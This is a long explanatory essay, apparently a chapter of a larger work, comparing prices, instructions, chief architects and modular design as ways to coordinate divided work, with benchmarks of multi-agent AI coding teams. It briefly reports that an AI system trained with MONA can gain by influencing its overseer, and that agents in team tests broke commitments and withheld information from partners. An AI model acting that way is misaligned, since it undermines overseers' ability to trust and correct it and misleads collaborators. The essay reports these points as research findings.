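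The Internet coordinates millions of separate senders by a method that closely resembles the rule for the test computer. Computers send data in small packets over shared links with limited capacity, and when they send too much in total, packets get delayed or lost. Under TCP, the set of rules that has long governed much of the Internet's traffic, each sender gradually raises its rate while its packets arrive and cuts it sharply when they don't. It does this without information about the capacity of any link or how many others are using it.

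Engineers designed TCP before anyone had described it as a pricing system. According to the engineer Daniel Palomar, researchers later interpreted it as an approximate way for many computers to solve a single optimisation problem together. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) provided much of the theory in *Rate control in communication networks*. They studied general versions of the rule of raising rates gradually and cutting them sharply, and proved that the rates settle at the values that maximise the network's "implicit objective function". The senders' adjustments keep increasing this network-wide total, although no sender calculates it.

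Boyd's *Decomposition Applications* describes a version with explicit prices. Each link has a price per unit of traffic, and a sender pays Λ, the sum of the prices along its route, for each unit it sends. The sender chooses the rate f that maximizes U(f) − Λf, where U(f) is the value of that rate to the sender. A link raises its price when it has too much traffic and lowers it when it has spare capacity. Each link needs to measure only the traffic passing through it, and each sender needs only the price of its own route.

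Suppose two links each have a capacity of 1. One sender needs both links, and two others need one link each. If a rate f is worth log f to every sender, each chooses a rate of 1/Λ, where Λ is the total price of the links it uses. The prices settle at 1.5 per link. The two senders that use one link send at a rate of 2/3, and the sender that uses both faces a total price of 3 and sends at 1/3, so each link carries exactly 1.

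Kelly and his colleagues call this division proportionally fair, which means that under any other possible division, the senders' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. For example, equal rates of 1/2 would raise the long route's rate by 50% and cut each short route's rate by 25%. Carrying as much traffic as possible would shut out the long route and raise the total from 5/3 units to 2. So the rule for adjusting prices and rates includes a judgment about how much each sender's traffic counts, and the engineers who chose TCP's rule made such a judgment without having to write it down.

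The success of congestion control is good evidence that prices, or signals that act like prices, can coordinate a very large number of separate decisions. But sending data suits this method unusually well. A sender can easily change its rate by any amount, many times a second. Boyd notes that until prices settle, senders together often exceed the capacity of some links. The worst result is usually a delay while a computer resends a packet. The shop's workers would find it harder to adjust if the owner allotted them 40 hours on Monday and changed it to 25 on Wednesday, after they had planned their tests. Packets from different senders also don't have to work together, whereas the shop's two login systems should have.

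### When an instruction works better than a price

The owner could reach the same division of test hours by assigning them directly instead of naming a charge. Suppose she gives each worker 30 hours and asks what one more hour would be worth. The past-orders worker says 0.09 and the other two say 0.18, so she moves hours from the past-orders page to the other tasks and asks again. If she moves hours in proportion to the differences in these values, with a suitable step size, three rounds bring her within a fraction of an hour of 10, 40 and 40. Boyd's lectures call this primal decomposition. One practical advantage is that no round assigns more hours than the computer has.

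The economist Martin Weitzman (1974) argues in *Prices vs. Quantities* that a planner must in principle know exactly the same things to set the right price as to set the right quantity. Repeated adjustment doesn't show that prices are better either, because the process takes unreasonably long if the steps are too small and may never converge if they are too large. In the shop's case, a step size of 0.01 would take the charge from 0.2 straight to zero, and the workers would then ask for unlimited hours.

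So Weitzman asked which method does less harm when the planner has to choose before knowing all the facts and then live with the choice for a while. In his model, producing a quantity q brings a benefit B(q) and costs C(q), and the planner is unsure what one more unit costs to produce. If the planner sets a price and the cost of a further unit turns out to be higher than expected by an amount u, the producer cuts output by u/C″, where C″ measures how fast the cost of each further unit rises. This saves money but also changes the benefit. When these effects are averaged over possible values of u, the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

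Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²),

where σ² is the variance of u and B″, a negative number, measures how fast the benefit of each further unit falls. A price is better when costs rise steeply and benefits fall slowly. A fixed quantity is better when a small shortfall or excess does a lot of damage.

Weitzman gives the example of ball bearings inside a large manufacturer. A shortage leaves machines and materials idle all along the production line, while a surplus only has to be stored. He also describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, because some could provide aircraft more cheaply than others. But offering a price and hoping the right number turn up could be disastrous.

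Prices become more attractive relative to fixed quantities when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because high-cost producers cut back while low-cost producers expand, and their errors partly cancel out. If C″ = 1, B″ = −3 and σ² = 1, Δ is −1 with one producer, so a fixed quantity is better. With ten producers whose costs vary independently, Δ is +0.35 and a price is better. But if their costs have a correlation of 0.9, Δ is about −0.87, close to its value with one producer. Weitzman expected high correlations among producers that use similar technology. Ten sessions of the same AI model might also have highly correlated costs, because a task that is unexpectedly difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the others.

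An owner might let workers trade their allotted hours as a compromise between prices and fixed allotments. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's model, finds that fixed allotments can be better than tradable ones unless the goods are perfect substitutes. Goods are complements when each is worth more alongside the other, as with two tasks that are useful only together. For complements, tradable allotments are never the most efficient of the three methods.

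### Choices that have to match

In the original shop, one worker built a password login and another built login links. Suppose passwords take the first worker 1 hour less than links, links take the second worker 3 hours less than passwords, and having two different logins adds 10 hours of repairs later. The shop then does 1 hour of extra work if both use links, 3 if both use passwords, and 10 if each uses the method that is faster for them.

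The owner might try to fix this by charging for links. A charge of 2 hours changes nothing, because links save the second worker 3 hours. A charge of 4 hours makes both workers choose passwords, and paying 2 hours to anyone who uses links makes both choose links. So a price can work, but only if the owner knows roughly how much each worker would save, and a small error brings back the 10-hour loss. If she instead tells both workers to use passwords, she loses at most 2 hours compared with the best choice.

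Milgrom and his fellow economist John Roberts call choices like this "design attributes." The planner knows in advance that the parts have to fit together, and a mismatch does much more harm than a slightly wrong common choice. A short instruction prevents the mismatch, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks share a choice, which depends partly on the software's architecture. The owner in the original example did not notice, and a charge on the computer's hours would not have helped them notice.

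Prices and instructions can also work side by side. The publisher's description of Milgrom's book *Discovering Prices* gives the example of airports. Charging airlines more at busy hours would encourage them to spread out their flights, but the airport would still need air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart. With controllers alone, airlines might waste scarce landing times. The shop could similarly charge for test hours while the owner decides which login everyone uses.

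### Why firms replace prices with instructions

The economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist when a factory owner could buy every hour of every worker's labour on a market. Economists of his time described the economy as a system that "works itself" through prices, yet inside a firm, a manager tells people what to do. Coase's explanation, as Eli Dourado's *The Nature of the Firm* summarises it, is that using prices has costs. People have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate contracts that cover whatever might happen. A firm makes sense when a manager's instructions cost less than using the market.

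Milgrom and Roberts develop the argument in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*. Drawing on work by Oliver Williamson, they give several reasons why no contract for future work can be complete. The parties can't foresee everything. Dealing with some problems as they come up is cheaper than planning for all of them. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so more detailed clauses may only lead to more disputes. Courts can enforce only terms that depend on facts they can verify. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the most important cost of using markets is the cost of repeatedly bargaining over short-term arrangements between independent parties.

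When the shop's work is split into weekly episodes, each task description is a short contract, and ten weeks need ten of them. Suppose the worker on the returns form finds that the bank won't refund a payment after 90 days. The task description doesn't cover this, so somebody has to decide whether to refuse late returns, offer store credit or leave the question for the owner. An employee would usually ask and get an answer, but a worker whose episode covers only the form may leave the question unresolved, and the next worker may never hear of it.

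AI services would probably lower some of these costs. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and a service of the kind Drexler describes, which has no goals beyond its own task, has no motive to exploit a client who depends on it. In a case Milgrom and Roberts discuss, Fisher Body refused in the 1920s to build its plants next to those of its customer, General Motors, reportedly because it feared that General Motors would then force down its profits. A service with nothing to gain from next year's contract would not have that reason to refuse. But quick negotiation doesn't help anyone foresee the bank's refund rule, and an owner who can't judge the code can't easily check that a service has delivered what it promised.

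Central control has drawbacks too. People inside an organisation spend effort trying to influence its decisions for their own benefit, and the organisation spends effort limiting this. Milgrom and Roberts call these influence costs and use them to explain why large firms don't take over everything. Similarly, even an AI system trained with MONA can gain by influencing its overseer.

Weitzman noticed that companies rarely use prices to allocate resources between their own divisions. He reported that Ford and General Motors had tried limited versions about a decade earlier and then returned to ordinary planning. He cautioned that the parts of a company may affect each other in ways that prices don't capture, and that this may be why they form one company. His evidence is half a century old, but it suggests that firms often already leave to the market the cases where prices work best, so the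 work that remains inside an organisation may be especially hard to coordinate by price.

### Decisions that a price leaves to the owner

In the test-computer example, a program of a few lines can do what remains of the owner's job by adding up the requests, subtracting 90 and changing the charge. The program contains no plan for the shop, stores only one number and would work equally well for three tasks or three thousand. Coordinating the use of a shared resource that can be divided finely therefore does not require an agent that pursues the shop's goal indefinitely.

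But the program depends on decisions the owner has already made. She set the 90-hour limit, although a high charge can give her reason to reconsider it. She also chose the three tasks, the step size, and the aim, which is to add up the tasks' values with equal weight and without letting any task count as essential whatever its value. If the shop also needed a fourth task, such as checking whether the product pages and the stock system still agreed, the charge would not reflect it, because no worker would be requesting hours for it.

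In the economy Hayek described, no single person makes most of these decisions for everyone. Anyone who sees an opportunity can start a business, like the shipper in his example who fills the empty holds of cargo ships, and nobody chooses the total that the economy maximises. Hayek wrote his essay in response to Oskar Lange, who defended a form of "market socialism" in which a planning board would set prices and adjust them by trial and error. The owner with her charge of 0.158 is closer to Lange's board than to Hayek's market. Letting services propose new tasks and bid for them would bring the arrangement closer to a market, but it would also give some services the job of looking for things to do.

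A price can't correct a mistake in the values either. Suppose the owner had told the past-orders worker that testing the page was worth √x, when in fact customers who see someone else's orders will leave the shop for good. The charge would still settle near 0.158 after four rounds, and the page would still get 10 hours.

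## Coherence of design and the role of a chief architect

Engineers of large systems have argued since the 1960s about failures like the shop's two login systems, where each part works but the parts do not fit together. One well-known answer is to have a few people design the system and many others build it.

### Why tests of the parts miss the failure

A specification lists what one part must do. The shop broke one requirement on the day of the sale, never to sell more than it has, and that requirement was part of neither task behind the overselling. The worker in week 4 could reasonably let a page show a stock count up to ten minutes old, since the checkout still got the true number from the warehouse. The worker in week 8 could reasonably let the checkout rely on the page, assuming the page was current. Each change depended on an assumption about another part that nobody had written down.

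A tester who works from the specifications will miss the problem for the same reason. The pages load fast enough and the warehouse gets fewer requests, so both tasks pass. To catch the failure, somebody has to test the pages and the checkout together, with more orders than coats in stock. A system with ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each group can interact in many ways, so nobody tests them all. Somebody who understands the whole system can pick out the few interactions worth testing.

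Other kinds of incoherence never cause a test to fail. Suppose customers cancel an order with a button, return a coat with a form, and cancel a gift card by writing to the owner. Each method works, but customers have to learn them separately, and whoever adds the next product has no pattern to follow.

### Brooks's case for few designers

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1960s and then its operating system, OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he used the term "conceptual integrity" for the quality of a design that reflects one consistent set of ideas. He considered it the most important thing in system design, and would rather leave out a good feature than include one that doesn't match the rest.

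Brooks argued that a programming system is easy to use only if it saves people more time in telling the computer what to do than they spend learning the system and looking things up. He therefore judged a system by how much it can do relative to the number of ideas its users have to master. Users can master a system faster if every part follows the same philosophy and uses similar techniques. He concluded that the design has to come from one mind, or from a very small number of minds that agree.

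Brooks compared software with cathedrals. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders wanted to improve on earlier designs. At Reims, eight generations of builders kept to the original plan, and each gave up some of its own ideas. So successive workers can produce a coherent whole if they accept a common plan. Brooks thought most software was less coherent than the cathedrals, usually because many people had designed parts of it separately.

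Large systems still need many people to build them. Brooks's solution was to separate architecture, which for him meant a complete description of what the user sees, from implementation, which is how the system works internally. The architecture of a clock is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned to read one clock can read any other, whatever the mechanism inside. Similarly, about nine models of System/360 worked quite differently inside but shared one architecture, so a small group could own the architecture while many engineers built the machines. This greatly reduces the communication needed, because 150 people form 11,175 pairs (150 × 149 / 2) who might need to agree, while ten people form 45.

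Brooks knew that this sounded like rule by an elite. He accepted that good ideas often come from implementers and users, but thought ideas that don't fit the basic concepts are best left out. If many important ideas don't fit, he thought the designers should start again with a new design. He also argued that implementation takes as much creativity as architecture, and implementers become more inventive when someone else has decided what the system should do.

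### Ten architects and 150 implementers

Brooks's main evidence is a decision of his own that went wrong, about who should write the detailed specifications for OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people who could do it in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager in charge of building the control program had 150 people. He said they could write the specifications on time, with the architects coordinating, and would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the larger group would also finish three months late and that its work would be much worse.

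Brooks gave the job of writing the OS/360 specifications to the 150-person control program team. The architecture manager had predicted that this would make the work late and lower its quality, and by Brooks's account he was right about both. The system also became far more expensive to build and change, and Brooks estimated that its lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

This is one manager's recollection, and the extra year is his own estimate. Nobody built OS/360 the other way for comparison. Brooks contrasted it with the System/360 hardware, where a small group controlled the architecture and the results were good. But the hardware project differed in other ways too. Its architects had enough time to work carefully and as much political power as the implementers. IBM was also building several models at once to the same manual, so an engineer whose machine did not match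 the manual could not easily get it changed.

Brooks's account also describes how ten architects kept a design consistent while a thousand people built it. About ten people contributed ideas to the hardware manual, but only two wrote it, because the writing involved many small decisions that had to be consistent. The architects met the implementers for half a day every week, and the chief architect decided whatever the group could not agree on. About 200 remaining disputes were settled in a two-week session once a year. Implementers were supposed to telephone the responsible architect with questions instead of guessing, and the architects circulated a weekly log of questions and answers. A separate group tested the product against the specifications and repeatedly found places where builders had misunderstood a decision.

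The architects' work therefore continued long after they had drafted the manual. The shop's owner could give every worker a list of rules. Two rules would have prevented both failures: each customer has one account, and only the warehouse system decides whether an item is in stock. But the owner would have to know enough to write them, and somebody would have to be there in week 8 to tell a worker whether the checkout may rely on the page.

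When one person controls the design, that person's mistakes can also affect much of the system. Brooks warned of the second-system effect, in which designers put into their second system all the extras that they cautiously left out of the first. For example, OS/360 permanently used 26 bytes of scarce memory to handle the date correctly on 31 December in leap years, a task he thought the operator could have done. His remedy was to decide in advance how much memory and time each small function was worth. Such a value resembles a shadow price, except that the architect sets it by judgment.

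Brooks kept to his main claim in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1995), which has a section called "The Central Argument: Conceptual Integrity and the Architect". In his 2010 book *The Design of Design*, he accepted that teams have to design modern products because no one person has all the knowledge needed. He thought teams are useful for finding out what users need, exploring alternatives and reviewing a design, but that the basic concept should still come from one person or a close pair. He also argued that designers can't establish all the requirements before they start designing, because they discover much of what they want along the way. An architect who wrote the shop's rules in week 1 and then left would miss whatever the designers learned in later weeks.

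### Hiding decisions inside modules

The computer scientist David Parnas offered a different remedy in a 1972 paper on how to divide a program into modules, the parts that different people write. He argued that a team should first list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of these decisions from the other modules.

Parnas's example was a small program that makes an alphabetical index of lines of text by every word in them. The obvious division has separate modules for reading, rearranging, sorting and printing the lines. All of these modules then depend on how the computer stores the text, so a change in storage means rewriting every module. In Parnas's division, one module stores the lines and the others get characters from it without relying on how they are stored, so the same change affects only that module.

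In the shop, a stock module could offer one operation, "reserve this many coats", which either succeeds or fails. The rest of the shop would not depend on how the module gets the number of coats. The worker in week 8 would then have to change the inside of this module, whose specification would include never reserving more coats than exist. Because that requirement would now apply to one part instead of the whole shop, a test of that part could catch the mistake.

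When design decisions are hidden inside modules, workers need to know less about one another's work, so they lose less context and need less supervision from an architect. But someone still has to choose which decisions to hide by guessing which are likely to change. Parnas's method also helps the people who change the code more than the people who use it. The three ways of cancelling a purchase could still confuse customers even if each were in a well-designed module.

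In 1975, Brooks thought that every programmer should be able to see how all the parts worked, and he doubted that teams could rely on Parnas's approach of hiding information. Twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right and that he himself had been wrong.

### Conway's law

In a 1968 article, the computer programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to produce designs that copy their own communication structure. In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

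Two parts can fit together only if the people who design them agree on how they connect. If those people never talk, the parts either have no connection or have one that nobody planned. In the arrangement with the test computer, each worker tells the owner only a number of hours. On Conway's account, the parts these workers build would share little besides a budget.

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) explains that an organisation's management structure, problem-solving habits and lines of communication limit which solutions its members look for. The study compared pairs of software products with similar functions, one from a loosely connected open-source community and the other from a company whose developers worked closely together. In each pair, the open-source product was more modular, meaning that a change in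 one part was less likely to affect others. *Product and Organizational Modularity* adds that loosely linked groups of specialists have no mechanism for integrating their knowledge, which makes modular designs more likely. These comparisons don't show whether the organisation shapes the design or the design shapes the organisation, since a modular program is also easier for strangers to work on separately.

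The wider evidence is mixed. Colfer and Baldwin (2010), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, reviewed 102 studies of whether the ties between people in a project match the dependencies between the parts they build. Most studies supported the idea, but support was weakest among open, community-based projects. The expanded version (2016) covers 142 studies and describes the match as common but not universal in industries and firms. It explains the match as a way to save mental effort, since people who don't depend on one another's work don't need to talk about it.

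Colfer and Baldwin attribute many of the exceptions to what they call actionable transparency. Contributors can coordinate without close ties if they can see the evolving design and act on what they see. The shop's successive workers partly have this, since each can read and change all the code, but they still built two login systems.

### Strong project managers in car companies

A car can also fail as a whole even when each part is good. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto's 1991 book *Product Development Performance* reports their study of 29 car development projects at 20 companies in Japan, the United States and Europe. They were interested in what they called product integrity. Internal integrity means that the parts fit and work well together, and external integrity means that the car matches what its buyers want.

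In some companies, a project manager only coordinated schedules, and the heads of the engineering departments made the decisions. In others, a "heavyweight" manager was also responsible for the concept of the car, spoke directly to working engineers and customers, and had the authority to settle conflicts between departments. Projects with heavyweight managers generally took less time and fewer engineering hours, and their cars did better on overall quality.

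Clark and Fujimoto report that Honda's team summed up one version of the Accord as a "rugby player in a business suit". A phrase like this can guide decisions that no specification covers. An engineer choosing a seat fabric or the sound of a door can ask whether it fits that description, and the project manager can object when it doesn't.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the manager. Heavyweight managers were most common in Japan, where companies also left more of the engineering to suppliers and overlapped the stages of a project more. Japanese projects took about 46 months on average, against about 60 in the West, and all of these practices may have contributed to the difference. Still, the study covers many more projects than the one failure and few successes Brooks drew on, and it supports a similar conclusion in a different industry.

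### Open-source maintainers as architects

Open-source projects look like a counterexample to Brooks. Thousands of people have contributed to Linux, most of them have never met, and nobody wrote a complete specification before the work began.

But much of the architecture already existed. Linux followed Unix, an operating system that a small group at Bell Laboratories had designed two decades earlier, so contributors already knew what Linux's commands and basic operations should do. The Apache web server had to follow the published rules by which browsers and servers communicate. In Brooks's terms, contributors to both projects were largely implementers of other people's architecture.

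A small number of people also decide which changes are accepted. Linux contributors send changes to the maintainer of the relevant part, who passes accepted ones up to Linus Torvalds, the founder. Torvalds has long enforced the rule that a change must not break programs that already run on Linux. This rule protects a property of the whole system that the author of one change might overlook. According to a 2002 study, nearly 400 people had contributed code to Apache, but 15 of them had written 88% of the added lines. Apache had no chief architect. Its core developers made decisions together, and any of them could veto a change.

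Unlike Brooks's architects, who draw up the design first, maintainers mostly choose among proposals. Rejecting changes that don't fit can preserve a good structure, but it may not be enough to repair a bad one. When Netscape released the code of its web browser in 1998, so many parts depended on one another that outsiders found it hard to contribute. A small team deliberately reorganised the code, and MacCormack and his colleagues found that the result was more modular than Linux at the time.

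Open-source projects therefore count against the claim that one person has to design a system in advance. They are consistent with the weaker claim that a few people with lasting knowledge of the whole system must be able to refuse changes. The shop's owner can also refuse a result on Friday, but she judges it against that week's task.

### Software that AI agents extend over many rounds

Recent tests of AI agents are closer to the shop's situation, because each session starts from what the last one left. No agent in the original study by Orlanski and colleagues solved any of the 36 growing problems from start to finish. Between the first and last stages, the pass rate on tests of explicitly requested features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

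Newer models have improved this only slightly. The table shows the highest-effort run listed for each model on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which covers the same 196 stages. It includes erosion (the concentration of complexity in a few functions) and verbosity (the share of a program's lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy).

| Model | Stages where the new features worked | Stages where everything so far worked | Erosion | Verbosity |
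|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 | 26 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Average of 473 human-run projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

In 30 of the 62 stages where GPT-6 Astra's new features passed all their tests, something required by an earlier stage did not work. Astra's code is now less wordy than the average human project, but its complexity is still more concentrated. The test is strict because an early mistake counts against every later stage until it is repaired, so the failures include both ordinary bugs and parts that don't fit together. The comparison with human projects is also loose, since no human team has worked through the same stages.

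Other benchmarks show a similar trend. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on long-term maintenance and found that changes that broke a working function became more frequent as the rounds went on. For 11 of the models, though, each break affected a smaller share of the tests over time. The researchers suspect that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark of 98 chained milestones on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

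Two studies disagree about whether badly designed code is to blame. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the insides of some functions from real programs, had AI agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the projects' existing tests. The agents then attempted a further change, starting from either this code or the human original. They succeeded less often on the AI-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons across models and sets of tasks, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

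Standard measures of code quality mostly failed to explain the difference. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted it better. Suppose one version of the shop's price function stops with an error when it doesn't recognise a product, and another returns a price of zero. Both pass every test that uses real products. But if a later worker builds a gift-card page expecting the error and the function returns zero instead, the page will give items away for free.

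This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that AI-written code had no such disadvantage once it passed all the earlier tests. The disagreement may come partly from how the studies tested later changes. Pan and colleagues checked that every test followed from the change's written instructions, while Patel and colleagues used the projects' original tests, which may depend on unwritten conventions that the human developers followed. If so, the AI-written code was worse mainly because it didn't follow the project's conventions, which is still a failure of coherence. The two studies also used different models, and both ran each case only once.

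One case from Pan and colleagues resembles a shortcut that an architect would have stopped. The task was to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The human developer defined once, for the whole file, which kinds of number the program accepts. The agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. On a later task, the agent failed when it started from its own code but succeeded when it started from the developer's.

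None of these benchmarks included an architect who followed the program from one stage to the next. Orlanski and colleagues came closest by prompting agents to write a plan before any code. Like their prompt that listed bad habits, this one produced cleaner code at the start but barely slowed the decline, and GPT-5.5 got everything right at only 8.2% of stages when using it. The agents planned without knowing the later requirements, and nobody checked the later stages against the plan, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a lasting architect could achieve.

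### Contradictions in one model's report

A single author doesn't guarantee coherence either. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, first had one language model write a whole security assessment of a small company. Each section looked reasonable, but the report rated a threat as highly likely two pages after calling the protection against it adequate. The final recommendations did not account for the budget limits stated at the start.

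The researchers then divided the work among six agents. At first each agent passed its result only to the next, and the agent writing recommendations proposed things that the company clearly could not do. The researchers then gave all the agents a shared record they could read and add to, which let the recommendations agent return to the original description of the company. They report that this improved quality more than any other change. A final agent edited the report for consistent style and checked it for contradictions.

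They acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison of the single model, the chain and the shared record on the same inputs, so their account is a set of observations from building one system. Other experiments do compare one agent with several. A drawback of the shared record was that it grew with every agent's contribution. On a computer that limited the model to 4,096 tokens, the six-agent system failed in all 30 attempts, while a single agent completed a simpler version of the task every time.

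## Experiments that split one task among many workers

Researchers have tested divided work directly, first with people and later with AI agents, and the results range from large gains to complete failure. Every task in these experiments had a definite end and a known way to score it. This makes them an easier case than the shop, where the goal continues after each job ends.

### Programmers who had ten minutes each

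In autumn 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, ran a game called Relay to test whether people could solve hard problems in pieces when nobody had time to understand the whole. The first player had ten minutes to write code and notes for a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need a short program. The next player continued from the code and notes for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer, which the website could confirm immediately. Like the shop's workers, most players knew only what their predecessors had written down.

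According to Ought (2018), 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours in total making 281 attempts on 40 problems, four of which they solved.

A programmer working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes for one of these puzzles. The average puzzle received seven attempts, or 70 minutes, so many relays probably ended too early to expect a solution. But the longest relay also failed. Its 41 players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle, and one wrong line of code remained at the end. The error was too hard to find in ten minutes in a program that other people had written.

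Reading time explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a puzzle needs 60 minutes of productive work. If each player spends 4 minutes of a 10-minute turn reading, ten players can solve it in 100 minutes. If reading takes 8 minutes, it takes 30 players and 300 minutes. If reading takes the whole turn, no number of players is enough. In Relay, reading time tended to grow because each player added to the notes. Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn on it. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a next step they could take without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

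Relay players also faced the same tradeoff as the shop's worker with the discount codes. Ought observed that a group did well when its members stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and instead improved the next player's position. People usually needed several attempts to learn this. It seemed to help when players spent part of a turn simplifying the notes, wrote tests for parts of the program and kept a task list that marked good next steps.

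The experiment can't measure how much was lost by splitting the work, because nobody worked on the same puzzles alone for comparison. Some players could not have solved the puzzles under any arrangement, and most were strangers who had no reason to trust one another's code. Ought's other experiment of that period gives a rough estimate of the extra time. Groups of seven to ten people answered reading-comprehension questions from a college admission test by breaking them into subquestions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that one person answers in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours. Ought suspected that the time limit had made the problem harder than necessary, and planned to limit how much text people could pass on instead of how long they worked.

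### One AI agent against several with the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, the agents worked apart and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out subtasks and reviewed the results over several rounds. In a third type of team, the members debated with one another, and a hybrid type had both a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

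All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone. This separates the effect of the team's structure from the effect of a larger total budget. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Type of task | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
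| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Repairs to real software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about a merger while another read the companies' official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and a single agent on the same task tended to run out of room before it had looked at enough sources. In Minecraft, one agent can craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place, and craft. Coordinated teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and they used much of their budget on messages.

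Using a team caused an average loss of 0.3% across all six types of task and four kinds of team. The individual results included a gain of 81% and a loss of 70%, so a developer can learn almost nothing about any particular task from the average.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The software repairs fit this rule. But a single agent completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, and teams improved on that by at most one percentage point. On the office tasks, a single agent completed 63%, and agents that debated with one another raised that to 66%. The statistical support for the 45% threshold is also limited, because the 260 combinations cover only six types of task. When the researchers allowed for this, the term in their model that directly links single-agent success to the benefit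 of extra agents was no longer reliable, and they describe it as a directional pattern.

All the named models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues report that newer models, which they had not used to build their rule, showed the same preferences among team structures.

### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. They calculated these factors from the agents' text to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. Failure rates differed much less. Over all tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, independent teams 63.0% and coordinated teams 53.7%.

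Independent teams do worse because nothing compares one agent's answer with another's. If one agent misreads a company's revenue, the wrong figure goes straight into the final answer. A coordinator reads each result before using it and can notice when two conflict. Coordination reduced omissions the most. These are errors where an agent fails to take account of something the work has already established. Single agents made them at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, independent teams at 24.1% and coordinated teams at 8.3%. So a coordinator can recover some lost context as well as catch mistakes.

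Coordinated teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, while single agents took 7.2 and completed about three times as many tasks for the same amount of text. Letting agents contact each other directly, in addition to working through a coordinator, increased the overhead further and raised the rate of misunderstandings from 1.8% to 12.4%.

One part of the experiment mixed strong and weak models in the same team. With all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is some evidence that the coordinator's job can be less demanding than the workers', but Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams only on web research, where coordinated teams did no better than single agents.

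### Failures between agents that can talk

*CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of programming agents that each add a different feature to the same real open-source program. Each feature can be built without the other, but the two agents' changes can clash when combined. The agents can message each other while they work. Across more than 600 tasks, pairs succeeded 30% less often on average than a single agent that built both features.

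Letting the agents talk did not solve the problem, because many messages were vague, late or wrong. Agents also broke commitments to their partners and acted on mistaken ideas of what their partners were doing. The worker on the returns form might receive the message "I'm handling the login" and still build a second login.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read transcripts from teams of language-model agents and sorted their failures into 14 types in three groups. Failures of specification include ignoring the task or an assigned role, repeating finished steps and not knowing when to stop. Failures between agents include withholding information that another agent needs, ignoring what another agent has said, and guessing instead of asking. Failures of verification include stopping too early and checking too little. In one example, the agent checking a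 team's chess program confirmed that the code ran but not that it followed the rules of chess. People who applied the categories separately agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the failures seen in teams, only those between agents require more than one agent. A single agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or check its work carelessly, as the earlier experiments on compaction found. A count of failure types in teams therefore overstates the harm caused by the split itself, unless it is compared with a single agent's results on the same tasks.

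### Two versions of one rule

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and every use of a file in 1,902 runs by teams of one to eight agents, and in a few cases sixteen. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the researchers split the description of a small order-processing program into four parts and divided them among the agents, who had to combine them. When the parts were consistent and the agents could use shared files, teams of two, four and eight succeeded in all ten runs at each size.

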